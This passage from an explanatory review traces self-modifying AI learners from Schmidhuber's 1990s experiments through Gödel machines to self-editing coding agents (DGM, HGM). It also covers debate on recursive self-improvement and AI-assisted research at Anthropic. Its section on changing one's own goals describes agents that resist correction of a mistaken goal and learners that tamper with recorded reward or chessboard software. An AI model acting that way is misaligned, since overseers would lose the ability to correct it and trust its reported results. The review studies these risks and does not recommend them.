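After about 100 million trials, the learner could compute the fifth function almost perfectly. Its most probable program subtracted y from z, subtracted that from x, squared the result three times and returned to the first cell. According to the final probabilities, a single pass had about a 73% chance of getting all five arithmetic instructions and their arguments right. The program contained no addition, so the learner had apparently replaced its solution to the first function instead of building on it.

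Schmidhuber and colleagues estimated that random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials, a billion times as many. Five instructions with three arguments each require a total of 20 choices among seven possibilities. That gives 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, combinations, which is consistent with this estimate.

But random search is a very weak comparison, because it neither learns nor benefits from a curriculum. Each function after the first needs only one more instruction than the one before. The second function adds a subtraction, and each later one adds the same multiplication, which squares the previous result. A learner that kept its old solution and looked only for the next instruction would have 7⁴, or 2,401, possibilities to try at each stage, and about 12,000 over five such stages. So a fixed learning rule that kept its earlier solutions could in principle get the whole billionfold speed-up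 from the curriculum. ALS was an obvious candidate, but Schmidhuber and colleagues did not try it, or any other fixed learner, on the same curriculum.

The curriculum also suited the success-story algorithm, which works poorly when the task changes abruptly. The task changed by 1% at a time, and only when the learner's performance was improving. Schmidhuber and colleagues write that the learner kept old self-modifications that were still useful and dropped those that were too specific to earlier functions. About 200 of roughly 500,000 self-modifications were still in effect at the end.

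The most direct evidence of learning to learn is a plot of how often the learner executed IncProb. The frequency rose sharply soon after the start and fell near the end. Schmidhuber and colleagues interpret the rise as the learner discovering that self-modification was useful, and the fall as its discovering that there was little left to learn.

The late fall in IncProb's frequency has a simpler explanation. By then the solution filled the first 20 program cells, and the instruction in the next cell sent the pointer back to the start. A learner that repeats this program rarely executes IncProb, so the frequency would have fallen even if the learner had discovered nothing about the value of self-modification. The early rise is harder to explain away, because only IncProb can change a probability, so the learner must have made its own self-modifications more frequent. It is still unclear whether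 this made later learning faster because, as in 1994, there was no run in which the learner could change everything except the way it modified itself. Schmidhuber and colleagues call it "quite difficult" to find out how far the learner used self-modification to learn how to modify itself, and say that the plot gives only a vague idea.

A comparison with a strong fixed learner came much later, on different tasks. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) compares a similar self-modifying learner with a recurrent Q-network, a neural network with a memory that learns by a fixed training procedure, in 20 partially observable mazes. With a fixed starting point, the self-modifying learner earned 31% of the best possible reward over its lifetime in the easy mazes, and the network earned 62%. In the hard mazes the figures were 2.3% and 30%, while random moves earned 1.0%. The self-modifying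 learner had 80 million steps to improve how it learned, but in the hard mazes it improved early and then hardly at all.

These figures count each move as one time step and leave out computing time, which the IDSIA researchers had insisted on including. Runs in the hard mazes took 40 to 50 days for the network and 20 to 60 hours for most of the self-modifying learners. The network earned about 13 times as much reward but needed at least 16 times as much computing time. Even so, if self-modification led to better and better self-modification, one would not expect a learner to stop improving early.

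### Several learners in one environment

When several learners share an environment, each one's task changes as the others learn. In *Solving a complex prisoner's dilemma with self-modifying policies*, Zhao and Schmidhuber (1998) applied the method to a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

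The most demanding task in the 1997 paper involved two self-modifying agents in a 600 by 500 pixel environment with obstacles. One agent had to find a key and open a door for the other. The second agent then had to go through, find another key and open another door, which cleared the way to the goal. Neither agent received any reward until one of them touched the goal, which earned that agent 5 points and its partner 3.

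At first the agents reached the goal only about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. Over a billion cycles, or 130,000 trials, the average trial length fell by a factor of 60, to roughly 5,000 cycles (the mean of four simulations). Several variants of Q-learning failed to solve the task.

This is an impressive result given how rare reward was at the start, and the agents achieved it without a curriculum of easier tasks. However, their instructions helped them considerably by letting them detect their own key, the matching door and the goal up to 50 pixels ahead, and turn relative to each. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* criticises such instructions because the programmer has to know in advance which objects will matter. The 60-fold improvement is also relative to the agents' own initial, random behaviour, so it does not show how much of the gain came from improvements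 in how they learned.

Zhao and Schmidhuber also put three agents in a pursuit game in which each was both predator and prey. An agent gained 1 point for catching its prey and lost 1 point when its predator caught it. All three accumulated more and more surviving policy changes, which Schmidhuber and colleagues attribute to improving strategies for pursuit and evasion.

The scoring makes it hard to tell whether the agents improved. Every capture adds a point to one agent's total and takes a point from another's, so the three totals always sum to zero. If all three agents had a checkpoint at the same moment, they could not all have earned reward faster after it than before. They can all meet the success-story criterion only because their checkpoints fall at different times, for instance when each has just had a period of low reward. This could happen by chance even if no agent had become better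 at the game. Matches between late and early versions of the same agent would be a better test.

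## Successors and the debate on recursive self-improvement, 2002–2026

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, a 2002 report published as a journal article in 2004, bluntly criticizes his own earlier work. He wrote that adaptive Levin search changed its probabilities in a heuristic, suboptimal way that was prone to overfitting, and that it could not improve the rule for changing them. Every success made other programs less likely, and nothing limited how much this could slow the search on the next task.

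When the new method, OOPS for short, finds a program that solves a task, it freezes that program. Later programs can run it, or copy it and edit the copy, but they can't overwrite it. On the next task, OOPS spends half of its time on programs that begin with the most recent frozen solution and the other half on fresh programs, which limits the time lost if the old solution doesn't help. If some program with probability p solves the task in t steps, OOPS needs at most about 8t/p steps.

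A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that will follow it, so a frozen solution may include a better way of searching. Schmidhuber tested this on a sequence of 60 tasks. The first 30 were to write k ones followed by k twos, for k from 1 to 30. Solving them took about a third of a day on a personal computer. The other 30 were versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a pile of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 30 disks, the shortest solution has 2³⁰ − 1 moves, more than a billion.

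Within a few more days OOPS found a single program that solved the Towers of Hanoi for every number of disks up to 30. Part of that program temporarily changed the search probabilities, which made the search about 1,000 times faster. This is a clearer case of learning to search than the maze experiments of 1997. But Schmidhuber had chosen the first 30 tasks to teach the method something about recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, and the puzzle's usual solution is recursive.

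OOPS works when the learner can test a candidate program and then start again. A learner with only one life can't do this, because testing even one way of behaving to the end would take its whole life.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed replacing such tests with proofs. A Gödel machine, which takes its name from the logician Kurt Gödel, starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the cost of each operation and whatever the designers know about the environment. The axioms also define a utility function u, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The machine changes its code only after proving that

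u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the current code).

Keeping the current code includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side already reflects any better change the machine might find later. A proof therefore shows that making this change now is better than waiting for another. The proof searcher is also part of the code, so the machine can rewrite it under the same condition.

Some proofs should be easy. If a change would double the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to make, the machine can prove it worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly. Other improvements may be real but impossible to prove from the axioms, or the proof may take more time or memory than the machine has. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine has to ignore such improvements.

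Unlike the Gödel machine, the success-story algorithm needs no axioms and can try anything, but it relies on evidence that may mislead it. For example, it keeps useless changes when reward rises for reasons unrelated to the learner's behaviour. A Gödel machine with an axiom stating that its behaviour did not affect reward would not rewrite its code, since no rewrite could be strictly better. But someone has to supply that axiom, and if it is false, the machine may reject good changes.

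The Gödel machine still appears to have no full implementation, though Ren and colleagues mention an early attempt from 2012. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible version as elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived, but the best-known system it then cites replaces proof with testing.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, explain why it is so difficult in practice to prove that a change will help. A new testing tool could hinder a program that writes code if the tool was designed for a different setup, even though it might seem certain to help. Better automated theorem provers would not be enough, because the proof would also need axioms about how a particular language model responds to the tool and what tasks the model will face.

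### Agents that edit their own code

A *coding agent* combines a large language model with ordinary software that gives the model instructions, tools and a procedure for working through a task. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the agent rewrites this software while the model stays fixed. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analysed the records of its test results, proposed an improvement and programmed it, which produced a new agent.

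A new agent passes the test if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Every agent that passes stays in an archive, and its score affects only how often the system picks it to produce further versions. Keeping weaker agents helped, since the best agent's ancestors included two that scored lower than their own parents.

On SWE-bench, a set of tasks that involve changing existing Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, among other things, to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts and pick the best. The changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet: the original agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the improved one 59.5%.

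Zhang and colleagues also ran the kind of control that the 1990s experiments lacked, in which the original agent, not the improved ones, made all the modifications. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is fairly direct evidence that better agents made better modifications. A version without the archive, which always modified the latest working agent, also did worse than the full system.

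The DGM is based on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score will also be better at producing improved agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found only a weak relationship. The correlation between the score that guides the DGM and the best score among an agent's later descendants was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), modifies the same kind of software but judges an agent by the combined pass rate of its family, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose every agent takes 10 tests. Agent A passes 6 and its two descendants pass 3 each, while agent B passes 4 and its two descendants pass 6 and 7. A's family has passed 12 of 30 tests (40%) and B's has passed 17 of 30 (57%), so the HGM will usually choose to modify B, although A itself scored higher. With this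 measure, the correlations rose to 0.78 and 0.63.

The success-story algorithm also judges a change by everything that follows it, including the results of later changes. Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, cite the 1990s papers and describe the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues cite his 1987 thesis and the Gödel machine, but their main text does not mention the success-story algorithm. Unlike the success-story algorithm, the HGM never undoes a change. It keeps the whole family tree and returns less often to unpromising branches. It can also run different agents on the same tasks under the same conditions, so a general rise in reward can't make a useless change look good, as it could for a learner with a single life.

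Wang and colleagues proved that a system that knew the true value of each family could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. But the proof assumes that tests are repeatable, that only the final agent matters, that finding proofs uses no resources and that every modification uses the same amount. These assumptions remove much of what made the original problem hard. The HGM also has only estimates of the true values.

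The table compares the HGM with the DGM and SICA, a similar system. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the best SICA agent so far makes the next change. Each of the three systems had a budget of 800 test runs.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | repeated errors after 360 runs | 25.4% | 572 |
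| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The HGM's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, so the savings in computing time are more convincing than the higher scores. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on 207 related tasks not used during its development. It solved 40.1% of them, about 11 more tasks than its ancestor (34.8%) and one more than the leading human-designed agent using the same language model (39.6%).

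Replacing the language model, GPT-5 mini, with the stronger GPT-5 raised the same agent's success rate by 8.7 percentage points, to 48.8%. The agent's own modifications had raised it by 5.3 points.

### Why the early systems did not scale

Ren and colleagues argue that the 1990s systems and related ones had to search vast spaces of low-level code or network weights. Modern language models can propose changes in ordinary language and familiar programming languages, which leaves far fewer candidates to try. This explanation reflects well on Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the survey and worked on the earlier systems, because it suggests that the ideas were sound and lacked only a good source of proposed changes.

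Some evidence supports this explanation. The function learner of 1997 made roughly 500,000 self-modifications, while the DGM more than doubled its scores with 80. But most of this difference comes from the language model, which had acquired a great deal of human knowledge about programming before the DGM began modifying itself.

Besides having a large space to search, the success-story algorithm could credit a change with reward that the change had not caused. Better proposals would not have fixed this second problem. One way to separate the two problems would be to have a language model propose changes to a learner with a single life, and compare the success-story algorithm with other rules for deciding which changes to keep.

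### Changing one's own goals

The learners at IDSIA could rewrite much of their policy, but they could not change the reward signal, the record of past reward or the rule for undoing changes, so they could not succeed by changing how success was measured. More capable systems might be able to do this, and whether they would depends on how they evaluate future outcomes.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analysed this question mathematically. Their agents receive a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and give later steps less weight, multiplying by a factor γ each time. The highest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. They distinguish three ways of evaluating the future:

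- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have by then. It can guarantee itself the maximum by switching to a function that always equals 1. A chess program of this kind that discovered a command for changing its own goal would use it and stop caring about chess.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions. It is indifferent to changes in its policy and may damage itself by accident.
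- A *realistic* agent uses its present utility function and also recognises that a changed policy will act differently. The chess program would leave its goal alone, because a version of itself that no longer cared about winning would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. Similarly, the Gödel machine can change its utility function only after proving that the change is better according to the old one.

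This protection also has a serious drawback. If the designers give a realistic agent the wrong goal, the agent will resist later attempts to correct the goal, because they look harmful by the standard of the goal it already has. For the same reason, it may stop itself from learning new values or exploring.

The IDSIA learners did not plan in this way. They tried changes, and the success-story algorithm judged the results by a fixed reward signal. This prevents a learner from changing its goal, but not from earning reward in ways the designers never intended. If a learner found a way to tamper with its recorded reward, as a student might alter a teacher's mark book, the algorithm would keep that behaviour. Everitt and colleagues point out a similar gap in their own theorem, since a realistic chess program might still tamper with the chessboard software so that it reports wins.

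In the DGM, the language model, the tests, the archive and the method of choosing which agent to modify are fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents also make the modification procedure editable. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. The fixed rule at IDSIA already evaluated the rest of the system, but it could only undo changes, not stop the learner.

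### How fast could self-improvement go?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design more capable successors could bring about an "intelligence explosion", because each generation would be better than the last at designing the next. Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends on how quickly the gains shrink as improvements become harder to find. If the first round adds 10 points to some measure of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20. If each round instead adds 10% more than the one before, the total grows without limit.

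The IDSIA learners are weak evidence against I. J. Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion. They show that a self-modifying loop can run for a billion steps without runaway improvement, and Schmidhuber and colleagues declined to predict how fast such a loop would improve. But both 1994 tasks had a best possible result, so progress had to level off however good the learning became. The learners also began with only a handful of simple instructions and almost no knowledge.

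The same experiments do little to support Good either, because a fixed learning rule might have produced similar bursts of progress and speed-ups.

The companies that build language models now have a more direct interest in recursive self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues that research could accelerate even if Claude does not become good at choosing research directions. People could spend most of their time choosing directions, which is a small part of the work, and leave the rest to Claude, so each researcher would direct far more work. As evidence, Anthropic cites a task in which models speed up a given piece of code. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

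This is a good argument that research will get faster. But the gains will compound only if the faster research also produces models that speed up the next round by a similar amount.

Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect slower progress, at least from systems like theirs. The underlying language model limits what the DGM can achieve, and one run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks. They hope future versions will also retrain the model, which they left out because it requires so much computing. The HGM results also suggest that the model matters a great deal, since replacing it helped more than all the agent's changes to its own code. A loop that trains a new model in every round will be much slower and more expensive than one that only edits code.

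At Anthropic, AI already does a substantial part of the work of building new models. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), published in September, gives the company's estimate for August 2026, when Claude worked under human supervision. The share was less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

It is less clear how much faster the research has become. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But he concludes that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. In August,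 Anthropic itself believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

This loop differs from a program editing its own policy. The learners at IDSIA changed themselves while running, and a fixed rule was used to evaluate the results by a single measure of reward. Claude helps to build its successors, separate models that Anthropic trains over months. People supervise the work, pay for the computing and decide what to release, using many measures of success. They can also reject a new model before anyone relies on it, whereas the success-story algorithm could undo a change only after the learner had used it.

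Anyone trying to measure how much Claude speeds up research faces a problem familiar from the 1990s. Anthropic has a single history, in which its computing power, staff and methods have changed along with its models. If research speeds up after a new model arrives, the speedup alone does not show how much the model contributed. Unlike the learners at IDSIA, though, the company could run controlled comparisons, for example by giving similar research tasks to teams with and without the new model.
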